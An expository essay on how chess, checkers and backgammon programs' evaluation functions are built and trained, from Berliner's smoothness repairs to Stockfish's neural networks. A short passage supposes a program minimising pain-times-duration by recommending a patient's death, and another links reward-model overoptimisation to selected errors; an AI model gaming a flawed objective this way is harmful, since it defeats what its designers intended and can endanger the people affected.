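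Let the kings be worth +0.5 to White in the middlegame and −0.5 in the endgame. If White avoids the exchange by moving the rook away, Black's rook becomes stronger, which costs White 0.3. (All these numbers are made up.)

| White's choice | Score with a sudden change | Score with a gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rooks | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Move the rook away | +0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 |

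With the sudden change, White moves the rook away. If the rooks come off a few moves later anyway, White is at −0.8 instead of −0.5. In the last column, the position counts as 30% middlegame before the exchange and 20% after it, so the kings are worth 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2 before and −0.3 after. White still loses 0.1 in king placement by exchanging, so smoothing hasn't removed the incentive to avoid the exchange. But the incentive is now too small to outweigh the damage that moving the rook away would do to White's position, so White exchanges. Stockfish's blend of middlegame and endgame totals has the same effect.

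Berliner, in *Making Judgments*, attributes this behaviour to the size of the step in the variable, not to the depth of the search, although it looks like the horizon effect. A deeper search would help in this position if it showed that White can't avoid the exchange. But while a deep enough search will find that a trapped bishop is eventually lost, the step in the formula remains at every depth. If White can avoid the exchange for as far as the search looks ahead, the program will keep making concessions to avoid it.

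Berliner had run into this with his own backgammon program, BKG. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) describes a version that sorted positions into classes, each with its own formula. It played better than a version with a single formula, but it played oddly near the borders between classes. For example, it could keep enemy pieces trapped rather than enter a race it was winning, because trapping counts for little in a race. Berliner also suspected that steps in the evaluation explained why Arthur Samuel's checkers program had gained nothing from terms that combined several features, since Samuel had reduced variables with wide ranges to as few as two values. He didn't test this on Samuel's program.

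### The suicide construction

Berliner's third failure comes from multiplying two quantities when the program can change one of them in a way nobody wanted. Let suffering be the intensity of pain times its duration,

$$S = I \times D$$

and let the program subtract $S$ from its score. People understand this as advice to reduce both pain and its duration. A program that can't do much about the pain may instead cut the duration to zero by recommending death.

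A separate reward for staying alive may not prevent this. Suppose $I$ and $D$ each run from 0 to 50, so their product can reach 2,500. If life is worth 1,000 points, a patient with pain of 40 and a duration of 50 scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 by living and 0 by dying at once. A value of 3,000 for life would be enough here, just as Shannon's 200 points for the king outweighed all the other pieces together. But programmers can't easily foresee how large a product can get in a formula with dozens of terms that they keep changing.

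A chess formula could contain the same mistake. Suppose it penalises a weak pawn by 0.5 for each enemy piece attacking it. With three attackers the penalty is 1.5, but the pawn is worth only 1. Losing the pawn therefore raises the score by 0.5, so the program will favour leaving it undefended, although the programmer meant the penalty to make the program protect it.

### Berliner's repairs

Going back to fixed weights would have avoided both the steps and the products, but the value of a feature really does depend on the rest of the position. Berliner kept the products and restricted them. His method, SNAC (smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients), uses evaluations of the form

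$$V = A_1F_1 + A_2F_2 + \dots + A_nF_n$$

where the $F$s are functions of the features, with no sudden steps, and the $A$s are multipliers that the program can hardly change within a few moves. Berliner called these slow multipliers *application coefficients*. He found that a game has dozens of useful features but seldom needs more than about six such coefficients.

For chess, Berliner suggested the stage of the game, the ease of winning, and the winning side's lead divided by the two sides' combined score. A side with 24 points against 20 has a ratio of 0.09, and one with 8 against 4 has a ratio of 0.33, though both lead by four points. The ratio changes gradually as pieces come off. The exact shape of such a transition didn't seem to matter much in his studies.

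The other repair is to freeze a variable, which means the program computes it once, for the position on the board, and uses that value throughout its search. If the patient's duration of life is frozen, death no longer reduces the suffering term. Freezing the stage of the game likewise stops White from improving its king-placement score by avoiding the exchange. However, the program then misses real changes in the frozen variable, as Deep Blue did with the values it fixed before each search.

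The evidence for these repairs comes from backgammon. Berliner had switched from chess to backgammon because he couldn't separate the quality of a chess evaluation from the effects of search. A backgammon player faces 21 possible throws of the dice, with about 20 ways to play each, so looking far ahead was impractical. His program BKG scored the position after each legal play and chose the best.

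BKG 8.0, the last version before SNAC, solved 45% of the 74 problems it could attempt in an intermediate textbook. BKG 9.7 solved 66% of all 77. The totals differ, but it matters more that Berliner had used these problems to set some of BKG 8.0's parameters, which should have helped that version. BKG 9.7 won 64% of the points in games between the two. Berliner's 1980 article gives 62.1% for such games in one place and 61.1% in another.

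The new version also contained 15–20% more information about backgammon. Berliner insisted that this could not account for the improvement, but he reported no test of the new information without the new method, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from smoothness. BKG 9.8 later beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a short exhibition match in 1979, though Berliner's own analysis found that Villa was the better player. The repairs may well matter more in chess, though the backgammon results can't show this. A chess search compares far more positions than the twenty or so plays BKG had to choose from, so it has more chances to run into a step.

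### Why the highest score is usually too high

A program can overrate its chosen move even if its formula has no steps, dangerous products or bias. Suppose every score equals the move's true value plus a random error, and the errors average zero. A move picked in advance will then be scored correctly on average. But the program picks the move with the highest score, and a positive error makes a move more likely to score highest, so the chosen move tends to be overrated.

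Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $s$ be a score and $v$ a true value, and let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is really best. Then

$$s_c - v_c \ge s_b - v_b$$

because the chosen option has at least as high a score as $b$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, averages zero or more.

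How much more depends on the number of options. If all $n$ options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is

$$\int x\, n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\, dx$$

where $f$ is the normal density and $F(x)$ is the probability of an error below $x$.

| Options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
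| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a position has 30 equally good moves and the evaluation's errors have a standard deviation of half a pawn, the highest-scoring move will seem about one pawn better than it is.

An overestimated move can still be a good choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate. The program loses nothing by choosing the most overestimated of several equally good moves, but it does lose when an error makes a worse move score higher than a better one. The overestimate also shrinks as the true values move apart, since the best option then tends to score highest because it is better. In a correction to their original article on the curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures for this case, but the pattern held.

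Errors that affect every move's score equally also do less harm. If a formula overrates White's pawn structure by half a pawn and no available move changes that structure, every score is too high by the same amount and the program chooses the same move. Many errors in chess are of this kind, because one move leaves most of the board unchanged. The dangerous errors are in features the program can change. These errors also tend to be systematic. A formula that overrates rooks on open files does so in every position, so the program will give up too much for open files in game after game. Training an AI system too hard against a learned reward model selects for errors in the same way.

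### Replies and deeper search

In chess, the opponent also helps choose the final position, so under minimax Black's replies select for errors in the opposite direction from White's moves. Suppose White has ten moves, Black has ten replies to each, all the positions are truly worth 0, and the errors are as before. A search of one half-move overrates White's choice by 1.5 on average, while a search of two half-moves underrates it by about 0.7. If White then has ten moves after each reply, a search of three half-moves overrates it again, by about 1.1. The errors partly cancel, but the score still favors whichever side moves last in the search.

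A reader might expect that deeper search at least leads to better moves. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that it need not. He considered regular trees without draws, in which every position where the choice matters has $m$ good moves and $n$ bad ones, and the evaluation makes independent errors. For almost any pattern of errors and all but finitely many of these trees, the chance of a correct choice approaches

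$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game. That is the chance of picking a good move blindly. More and more often, all the moves come back with the same score, so the program has to choose between them at random.

The theorem concerns artificial trees, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for the effect in a game with actual rules, invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of a board gets a random 1 or 0, and the players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away. If the last square is a 1, the player who made the last move wins, and otherwise the opponent does. The natural evaluation is to count the 1s that are left. With 14 moves to go and a choice between a winning and a losing move, a search of one move chose correctly 60.1% of the time and a search of twelve moves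 50.1%, about the same as chance. The deeper search did worse even though it evaluated positions nearer the end of the game, where the count is much more accurate.

Nau then changed the game so that each move added one point to a running total or subtracted one, and a square became a 1 if its total was positive. Positions close together in the tree therefore tended to be about equally strong. In simulations with everything else unchanged, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% when searching one move deep to 98.1% when searching twelve. Nau thought chess was more like this second game, because a good position usually leads to other good positions.

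Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, found that deeper search may do no harm in a model without this similarity between neighbours if scores can take many values instead of just "win" and "loss". With only two values, errors can grow quickly. If both of White's moves lose and the evaluation mistakes each loss for a win 10% of the time, White's position looks won 19% of the time. With many possible scores, a clearly lost position is unlikely to look won. Taking the maximum can even correct errors, because when the best move's score is too low, another move's score may exceed it and bring the maximum closer to the truth. In Luštrek's work, deeper search did harm mainly when there were few possible scores, many moves per position and little similarity between neighbours.

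Chess engines score positions on a fine scale, and neighbouring positions in the search are similar. In practice, engines play better when they search deeper. Crafty's agreement with human experts rose with every extra half-move of search. But the evaluation also tends to make the same errors in similar positions, and deeper search can't correct an error that is the same in every position it reaches.

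### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a position in which the side with less material holds a draw because the opponent has no way to break through. Berliner gives an example from a simple pawn ending. White is a pawn ahead and wins by walking the king through a3 to attack Black's pawns. Adding a white pawn on b4 and a black pawn on b5 makes the position a draw. White is still one pawn ahead, so a formula that counts only material gives both positions the same score.

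Berliner expected every program of 1974 to misplay even the winning version. It would move the king to the most central square it could reach, because the formula rewarded central squares, and then have to move it back, because any other king move lowered the score. The winning route is longer than those programs could search, and its early moves don't raise the score.

A deeper search would find that route, but it wouldn't help much in the blocked version, where White can move the king around without repeating positions and still be a pawn ahead at the end of every line. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a search might have to go 100 half-moves deep to find that the extra pawn is worthless. In 2020 a reader commenting on Friedel's article posted another drawn position and wrote that most engines still didn't recognize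 that the side with the large material advantage couldn't win. This is only one reader's report, but it is consistent with this explanation.

The program can also bring about such a position by choosing the move with the highest score. Suppose it is three pawns ahead in an open position that it would win. It can capture a fourth pawn, but only by letting the opponent block the last way into their position. The formula gives +3 for the open position and +4 for the closed one, so the program takes the pawn and the game ends in a draw.

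Programmers tried to reduce the score of such positions in advance. Berliner's coefficient for the ease of winning depended on how many pawns the stronger side had left and how blocked the position was. Stockfish's scaling of drawish endings and Hyatt's penalty for blocked pawns had a similar effect. These rules apply to categories of positions and can misjudge individual ones. Many endings with opposite-coloured bishops are wins, and a fortress can depend on whether a single pawn stands on b4.

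## What a fitted evaluation is trained to match

Programmers can also have a computer fit the weights to data, which requires a training target for the evaluation to match. Shannon's exact function would be ideal, but nobody can compute it for most positions. Programmers have instead used the program's own later scores, the moves of strong players, the results of games, and the scores of a stronger evaluator. All of these differ from the true value of a position, and an evaluation that closely matches its target will reproduce the difference.

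### The program's own later scores

Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn without a teacher. A program usually judges a position better by searching a few moves ahead than by applying its evaluation formula directly, so it can use the search to correct the formula. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described two ways of doing this.

The simpler method was to save positions from the program's games along with the scores that a search of, say, three half-moves had given them. When a later search of the same depth ended in a saved position, the program used the stored score, which was as good as searching six half-moves. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middlegame hardly improved. Samuel estimated that the middlegame would need at least twenty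 times as many positions.

His other method changed the weights, so that what the program learned also applied to positions it had never seen. At each turn, the program subtracted the score its formula had given at its previous turn from the score its search gave now. If the difference was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. A negative difference called for the opposite change. Samuel remarked that a perfect system of this kind would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

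But a program can also get rid of the differences without learning anything. Suppose the evaluation gives every position the same score $c$. Then for any two positions $P$ and $P'$,

$$f(P') - f(P) = c - c = 0$$

If a program evaluates positions by counting the squares on the board, every position gets the same score. The scores agree perfectly but give no basis for choosing one move over another. Samuel gave this example in a footnote.

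Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on piece advantage and letting the program adjust only the others. Since pieces do leave the board during a game, the score had to change, and the program could give weight to other features that predicted the change. Samuel also had to set the sign of the fixed weight, because with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He described the piece-advantage term as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

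The program therefore learned mostly which features lead to winning pieces, which doesn't always win the game. In the terms of the first section, the later scores were the training target and game results served as an acceptance test. Alpha, the learning version, played against Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to redirect learning that had gone wrong.

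Alpha's learning was erratic at first. Over 28 games, at least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. One cause was that the opponent's blunders raised Alpha's score, and Alpha attributed the rise to whatever features the earlier position happened to have. Samuel made it learn less from rises than from falls, and added new features less often. In the next 28 games Alpha lost four times instead of twelve, but Beta was also an easier opponent in that series because it adopted Alpha's improvements less often.

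People who played the program at the end of the first series called it better than average. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that this method learned quickly but soon plateaued because it still relied on a list of features written by people.

### The moves of strong players

Expert games provide a target that doesn't depend on the program's own scores. In the late 1980s the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, fitted about a hundred weights to 868 grandmaster games. They assumed that each move by the winner was better than the alternatives. The program searched every legal move three half-moves deep, played out the captures, and compared the scores at the ends of the lines. If another move scored higher than the grandmaster's, the fit shifted the weights to narrow or reverse the gap. The team left out cases where a move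 changed the score by more than half a pawn, because a tactic that the evaluation couldn't detect had probably caused the change.

The program came to agree with the grandmasters more often without really playing better. Gomboc and colleagues report that the team concluded that maximising agreement was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly. The team later got better results by scaling each correction to how badly the program had misjudged the move. Even then, the best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, while agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30.

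The team also noticed that the scores of good and bad moves were moving closer together. Fitting weights to reduce gaps can easily have this effect. If the grandmaster's move scores 0.6 pawns below the program's top choice, halving every weight cuts the gap to 0.3, but the program still chooses the same move. Deep Thought's fit instead balanced the features against each other so that their effects partly cancelled. The extreme case would be Samuel's constant score, which has no gaps. The team added a correction that kept the scores spread out.

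For several reasons, an evaluation that matches more grandmaster moves may not play better. A position may have three equally good moves, and the fit will count two of them as errors. The grandmaster may also have calculated much further than three half-moves, in which case the fit changes positional weights to match a move chosen for tactical reasons. The team got better weights when they searched deeper during fitting. Some features came up so rarely in 868 games that their fitted weights were unreliable.

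A fit can allow for this by limiting how much any one disagreement counts. Let $x$ be the score of the expert's move minus the score of an alternative, in pawns. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, compare several formulas for the penalty. One that they derive from work by Tony Marsland is $\max(0, -x)^2$. Gerald Tesauro's *comparison training* uses

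$$\left[\sigma(R(x)) - 1\right]^2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $R(x)$ is $x$ if the expert's move scores no higher than the alternative and $cx$, with $c$ greater than 1, if it does. With $c = 2$ the penalties are:

| Expert's move minus alternative | Marsland | Tesauro |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| −5 | 25 | 0.99 |

Under the squared penalty, a five-pawn disagreement counts as much as 25 one-pawn disagreements, but under Tesauro's penalty it counts less than twice as much as a single one-pawn disagreement. Tesauro's penalty is also almost flat at −5, so a small change in the weights barely reduces the penalty there, and the fit concentrates on close decisions. Reward models, which also learn from comparisons, use a related formula.

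The Deep Blue team refitted only one group of the machine's weights, using comparison training. Tesauro applied the method to a database of expert positions and found that the 1996 machine had given too little weight to king safety. The team raised those weights for the 1997 match, and Gomboc and colleagues report that later analysis showed the change was important. Hoki and Kaneko note that Tesauro did not explain whether the procedure set the new weights automatically. Either way, comparison with expert moves was useful because it revealed a mistake that years of hand tuning had missed, even if it could not be relied on to set all 8,150 parameters.

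Other attempts did worse. Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* records that Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on their checkers program Chinook in 1990 but never matched their hand-tuned weights. As late as 2003, the chess programmer Diepeveen wrote in *deep blue's automatic tuning of evaluation function* that many had tried automatic tuning and all had failed.

That claim was too broad even then, and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, later provided a large counterexample. Hoki and Kaneko fitted about forty million parameters of their program Bonanza to expert moves, and it won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship. In their experiments, a closer match to the experts was associated with stronger play. Their method took small steps and added a constraint and a penalty on the weights, which kept the scores within a sensible range. There was also more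 to gain from fitting in shogi, because material matters less than in chess and a program depends more on the rest of its evaluation.

Samuel had also turned to expert games, because learning from them was much faster than learning from play, but he came to doubt this method too. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue to his earlier papers, he wrote that the program was given the experts' moves but never the reasons for them, and had to credit or blame all the features more or less indiscriminately. He called its progress "a triumph of brute speed". Even players below master level had found ways to lead the last version into positions that it played very badly.

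### The results of games

A result needs no expert to interpret it, and it is the objective itself. To fit an evaluation to results, a programmer first has to convert scores into expected results. The usual curve, which the Chess Programming Wiki plots for scores $s$ in pawns, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-s/4}}$$

This is the Elo formula with one pawn in place of 100 rating points. A score of +1 (100 centipawns) therefore predicts 0.64 points for White.

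Suppose White is a knight up and two pawns down, everything else is equal, and the game ends in a draw. With a knight worth 3 and a pawn worth 1, the score is +1. The prediction was 0.64 and the result was 0.5, so the score was too high by this evidence. To reduce the squared error $(r-p)^2$, where $r$ is the result, the fit changes each weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \cdot 2(r-p)\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\ln 10}{4}\,F_i$$

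where $F_i$ is White's count of the feature minus Black's and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, everything before $F_i$ comes to −0.037. White has one extra knight, so the knight's weight falls to 2.963. White has two pawns fewer, so $F_i$ is −2 and the pawn's weight rises to 1.074. The new score is 2.963 − 2.148 = +0.81, which predicts 0.615. The weights of features that were equal on both sides don't move.

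One draw is very weak evidence of a knight's value, so in practice the steps are much smaller, or the fit adds up the errors over many games before making a change. The fit settles when positions that score +1 average 0.64 points per game, for example from 45 wins, 38 draws and 17 losses in 100 games.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* describes how the developer of the engine Texel fitted about 400 weights to game results, using 8.8 million positions. He first multiplied all the scores by 1.13, which made the curve that converts scores to predicted results fit his existing evaluation. With this scaling, a one-pawn lead predicted a result of 0.66. The positions came from only 64,000 games, and all the positions in a game share its result, so he thought of the data as 64,000 independent events. He considered that more than enough for 400 weights.

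If every position is labelled with the game's final result, a good position on move 20 counts as lost when the player blunders on move 60. If such blunders are equally common on both sides, their effects average out over many games.

A feature that is merely a symptom of winning causes more lasting trouble. In a forum discussion reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, the programmer Bas Hamstra described a game his program lost after losing a piece. The winner also had more mobility, as the side with an extra piece usually does, so the fit kept raising the weight on mobility, to "ridiculous values". A fit can separate mobility from material if the data contain enough positions in which they favour opposite sides. Otherwise, the search will start giving up material for mobility, and the correlation that produced the weight won't hold in the positions that follow.

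As of 2014, Hoki and Kaneko knew of no decent evaluation function for chess or its relatives that had been fitted to wins and losses. The top chess programs were said to tune some weights automatically, but Hoki and Kaneko had found no publication describing how, so programmers may have been ahead of the published research. In Othello, fitting to game results had worked much earlier. Gomboc and colleagues describe how Michael Buro first fitted the chance of winning and later the final difference in discs, with much better play the second time. Players gain nothing extra by winning by more discs, but the margin provides more information about each game than the result alone. Buro's second program also used thousands of pattern features, so the change of target can't explain all of the improvement.

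### TDLeaf and KnightCap

Samuel's comparison of successive scores can be combined with the result of the game. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, did this for a chess program called KnightCap, with a method they named TDLeaf. It works as follows:

1. At each turn in a game, the program searches and saves the position at the end of the line it expects, known as the principal leaf. The evaluation of that position decided the score, so its features are the ones to credit or blame.
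2. The program converts the leaf's score to a number $v_t$ between −1 and 1. KnightCap's conversion made a one-pawn lead worth 0.25. After the game, the result (1, 0 or −1) becomes the last number in the series, $v_N$.
3. It computes the differences $d_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$.
4. It changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \nabla v_t \sum_{j=t}^{N-1} \lambda^{\,j-t} d_j$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\nabla v_t$ says how much each weight affects the score of leaf $t$. The inner sum is the correction to that score. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how far back a surprise counts. Suppose KnightCap scores three successive positions at +0.25, +0.20 and −0.30 and then loses:

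| Score | Change to the next | Correction, λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.74 | −1.25 |
| +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.99 | −1.20 |
| −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

With λ = 1, every score moves towards the result, as in the previous method. With λ = 0, each score moves only towards the next one, as in Samuel's method. Unlike in Samuel's method, though, a constant score no longer meets the training target, because the last score is compared with a real win, draw or loss. KnightCap used λ = 0.7, a value based on the typical delay before a mistake takes effect. In this example, the largest correction goes to the second position, just before things went wrong.

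KnightCap began with values for the pieces and zero for everything else. It played people and other programs on an internet chess server, where its rating was about 1650 after 25 games without learning. After 308 games and three days of learning, its rating was 2150, about the level of a human master. Two repetitions gave similar results, though one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program was short of memory.

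This speed depended on KnightCap's starting weights. In another experiment, Baxter and colleagues initially gave every feature, including the queen, the weight of a pawn. In the best of three attempts, the rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than a thousand games. The weights learned from the normal start were perhaps 50 to 100 rating points better than a set chosen by hand. Starting from the hand-chosen set led to a slightly higher peak, 2632 against 2575 on a second server, although Baxter and colleagues warn that these figures are very noisy.

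KnightCap's learning also depended on its opponents. Players on the server prefer opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met stronger opponents as it improved, and they led it into positions it misjudged. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version that had learned online. KnightCap had no randomness in its play, so many of its games against itself were nearly the same.

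Around the same time, Don Beal and Martin Smith had more success with self-play on a simpler task, fitting only the values of the pieces. They made some moves random and got sensible values after about 2,000 games. Each of five learned sets then won a match against the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. Smith (2000) found in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* that the program did not need deep searches to learn effective weights. The evidence on this is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues later used a similar method to get Chinook to learn weights as good as their hand-tuned ones, and they had the best results when it searched as deeply in training as in play.

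KnightCap also had a rule against learning from its opponents' blunders. When the score rose from one turn to the next, the program set the difference to zero unless it had predicted the opponent's move, but it always counted falls. Without this rule, training would raise the score of the position before an opponent's blunder, and KnightCap might learn to favor positions where its opponents had happened to go wrong. Samuel had weakened the effect of rises for the same reason forty years earlier.

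In both programs, people decided what the evaluation should estimate. If the aim had been only to predict KnightCap's results on that server, its opponents' blunders would have been good data. Ignoring them moves the target towards the value of a position against good replies. It should also make the fitted scores somewhat too pessimistic, because a correct evaluation's rises and falls average zero and this rule drops some of the rises. KnightCap's developers later relaxed the rule for opponents rated at least as high as KnightCap, because they thought predicting a stronger player's blunders was a useful skill, but they couldn't tell whether this made a difference.

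How well the program plays also changes what its results mean. Baxter and colleagues observe that a chess program looking only one move ahead would lose most games against reasonable opponents, and so learn to value all positions as lost. Those values would predict the program's own results quite accurately. The evaluation would again be nearly constant, this time with the results of real games as the target.

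With its new weights and many more features, KnightCap easily beat versions of Crafty that could search no deeper than it did. Faster programs that searched more deeply still routinely crushed it. KnightCap's developers doubted that a better evaluation could fix this, because it would have to detect tactics without searching through the moves. Hoki and Kaneko judged in 2014 that no chess evaluation tuned in this way had reached the level of the best handcrafted ones.

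AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, showed that self-play could supply the results after all. It played about 44 million training games of chess against itself, and chose its moves partly at random so that the games differed. Its network has a value output, which estimates the result, and a policy output, which gives its preferences among the moves. For each position in a game that ended with result $z$, the training adjusted the network to reduce

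$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $v$ is the value output, $p_a$ is the policy output for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to that move. (A further small term discouraged large weights.) The value output thus had only the result as its target, like Texel's evaluation, while the policy output learned to anticipate the program's own search.

This removes human opinion from the target, but the results still depend on the players. If AlphaZero can't yet win a certain ending, it will learn from its games to evaluate that ending as a draw. As the program improves, it generates new games and the target changes. The random moves also help, because the program will sometimes try a plan that its current evaluation rates as bad and win with it.

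### Scores from a stronger evaluator

Stockfish's first neural networks, in 2020, were trained to predict the scores from Stockfish's own searches. Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth, using the handcrafted evaluation that the networks were about to replace. These were NNUE networks, small enough to use in a fast search.

A network trained on scores from searches with the handcrafted evaluation can outperform that evaluation. It immediately gives a score that the handcrafted evaluation needed a search to find, and Stockfish then searches with the network. Samuel's stored scores had the same advantage when they turned a search of three half-moves into one of six. The network can therefore improve play without being more accurate than the search that produced its training scores, as long as it is more accurate than the handcrafted evaluation without a search and not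 much slower.

Which errors it inherits depends on their kind. Write the teacher's score for a position as

$$y = v + b + e$$

where $v$ is the true value, $b$ is an error the teacher makes in all positions of this type, and $e$ is an accidental error that averages zero. A fit that minimises squared error tends towards the average label for positions it can't tell apart, which is $v + b$. With enough positions the accidental errors disappear, so the pupil can be more reliable than any single label. But no amount of data removes $b$.

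Search removes some of the handcrafted formula's systematic errors from the labels before the network is trained on them. If the formula overrates a trapped bishop and the search is deep enough to reach the bishop's capture, the label is right. In a fortress, the search doesn't help. If White is three useless pawns ahead, the label is about +3 even though the position is drawn, and a network trained on a billion such labels will learn to reproduce that error very accurately.

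Game results, by contrast, are noisy. In the earlier example with 45 wins, 38 draws and 17 losses, individual results have a standard deviation of 0.37 around the average of 0.64. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 340 independent games. A single label from a teacher whose scores for this type of position are consistently off by 0.02 is about as accurate, but more labels from the same teacher won't reduce the error. Stockfish's training software can therefore set the target between the teacher's score and the result of the game the position came from.

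Later Stockfish networks were trained on evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. For Stockfish 19, according to the release notes, the developers rescored all the training positions with a strong Leela network, so positions from different sources have labels from the same network and on the same scale. The new version gained up to 44 Elo over its predecessor, but the developers also changed the network's inputs and other parts of the training, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the rescoring alone.

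Leela's network had learned from the results of games Leela played against itself, so those results shape Stockfish's evaluation only indirectly, through Leela's evaluations. If Leela tends to misplay a type of position, its results there will be poor and its network will underrate the position. Stockfish's network will then learn the low score, even if Stockfish could win the position with its deeper search.

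Match games might not expose such a mistake. If the new network and the current one both learned from Leela, they will tend to misjudge the same positions, and neither will gain much from the other's errors.

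## How neural networks replaced the hand-written features

Samuel's program, Texel and KnightCap had different training targets, but all three fitted weights to hand-written features. A neural network can learn its own features during training. Programmers were trying this in chess in the 1990s, yet Stockfish kept its handcrafted evaluation until 2020. The early networks were too slow, had too few games to learn from, or missed tactics.

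### Forming a feature

Suppose a white pawn on e3 or e4 is worth 1, but the two together are worth only 1.5 because they are doubled. Let $x_3$ be 1 if there is a pawn on e3 and 0 otherwise, and define $x_4$ the same way for e4. No weighted sum of these two inputs gives the right values, because if each pawn alone counts 1, the pair counts 2. With a weighted sum, a programmer has to write a test for doubled pawns and add it as a third term.

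A network can build that test from a *hidden unit*, a number it computes from the inputs and uses in later calculations:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_3 + x_4 - 1)$$

This unit, $h$, is 1 when both pawns are present and 0 otherwise, so $x_3 + x_4 - 0.5h$ gives the right value in every case. The numbers inside the unit are adjustable, like the −0.5 outside it, so training can find all of them from examples without anyone writing a feature for doubled pawns.

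David, Netanyahu and Wolf had earlier used genetic algorithms to tune chess programs to grandmaster level. In *DeepChess* (2016), they class that work as optimising the weights of existing features, because somebody had already written an evaluation function containing all the features.

Listing more features helps only up to a point. The strongest shogi programs of early 2018 added up learned weights for arrangements of three pieces, an approach Bonanza had made popular. Nasu (2018) points out in *EUNN* that such a sum can't directly express that an arrangement helps in one situation but is wasted in another. The Deep Blue team had the same problem with rooks on open files and solved it by splitting the feature by hand.

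### NeuroChess, Giraffe and DeepChess

In the mid-1990s, Thrun trained a network called NeuroChess on the results of games (*Learning To Play the Game of Chess*). He represented each position with 175 hand-designed features, supplied by Hans Berliner, instead of the bare board. He did this because networks learn more easily when similar inputs have similar values, but moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

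Tactics made the shortage of data worse. When a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the king has to move and the queen is lost. A network trained on game results needs many examples to learn that the queen's position relative to the knight matters here and the number of weak pawns doesn't. Thrun therefore trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict how the features would change over the next two half-moves. NeuroChess used this second network to estimate which features mattered in a given position.

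With this help, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched to depth 2, compared with 239 without it. The 316 wins are the 13% that later papers quote. When GNU-Chess searched to depth 4 and NeuroChess stayed at depth 2, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400. Thrun's network took about a hundred times as long to compute as GNU-Chess's evaluation, and Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, says Thrun blamed this slowness for the disappointing results. But it can't explain these scores, because Thrun fixed the search depths in advance, so the slow evaluation didn't reduce how deeply NeuroChess searched. With equal time, NeuroChess would have done worse than it did at equal depth.

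NeuroChess also tended to move its queen to the centre within the first three moves, which is usually a mistake. Most of its training positions came from grandmaster games. Grandmasters put the queen in the centre when it is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in those games. The tendency disappeared when Thrun used more self-play, but training then took far longer.

Lai's own program, Giraffe, ran on much faster hardware and used 363 inputs. These included the coordinates of each piece, how far the rooks, bishops and queens could move in each direction, and the least valuable attacker and defender of every square. Lai argued against the obvious encoding, with one yes-or-no input for each kind of piece on each square, because it changes exactly as much when a bishop moves one square as when it moves across the board.

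Giraffe started from a simple count of material and learned by TDLeaf from games it played against itself. Each game began from one of about 175 million positions, which Lai made by playing a random legal move in positions from computer games. In 72 hours on a 20-core machine, Giraffe's score on a test of positional judgement rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 points out of 15,000, comparable to top engines. But the test was designed to leave out deep tactics, and Giraffe's search was several times slower than theirs. It played at about the level of an International Master, one title below grandmaster, while the best engines were far stronger than any human.

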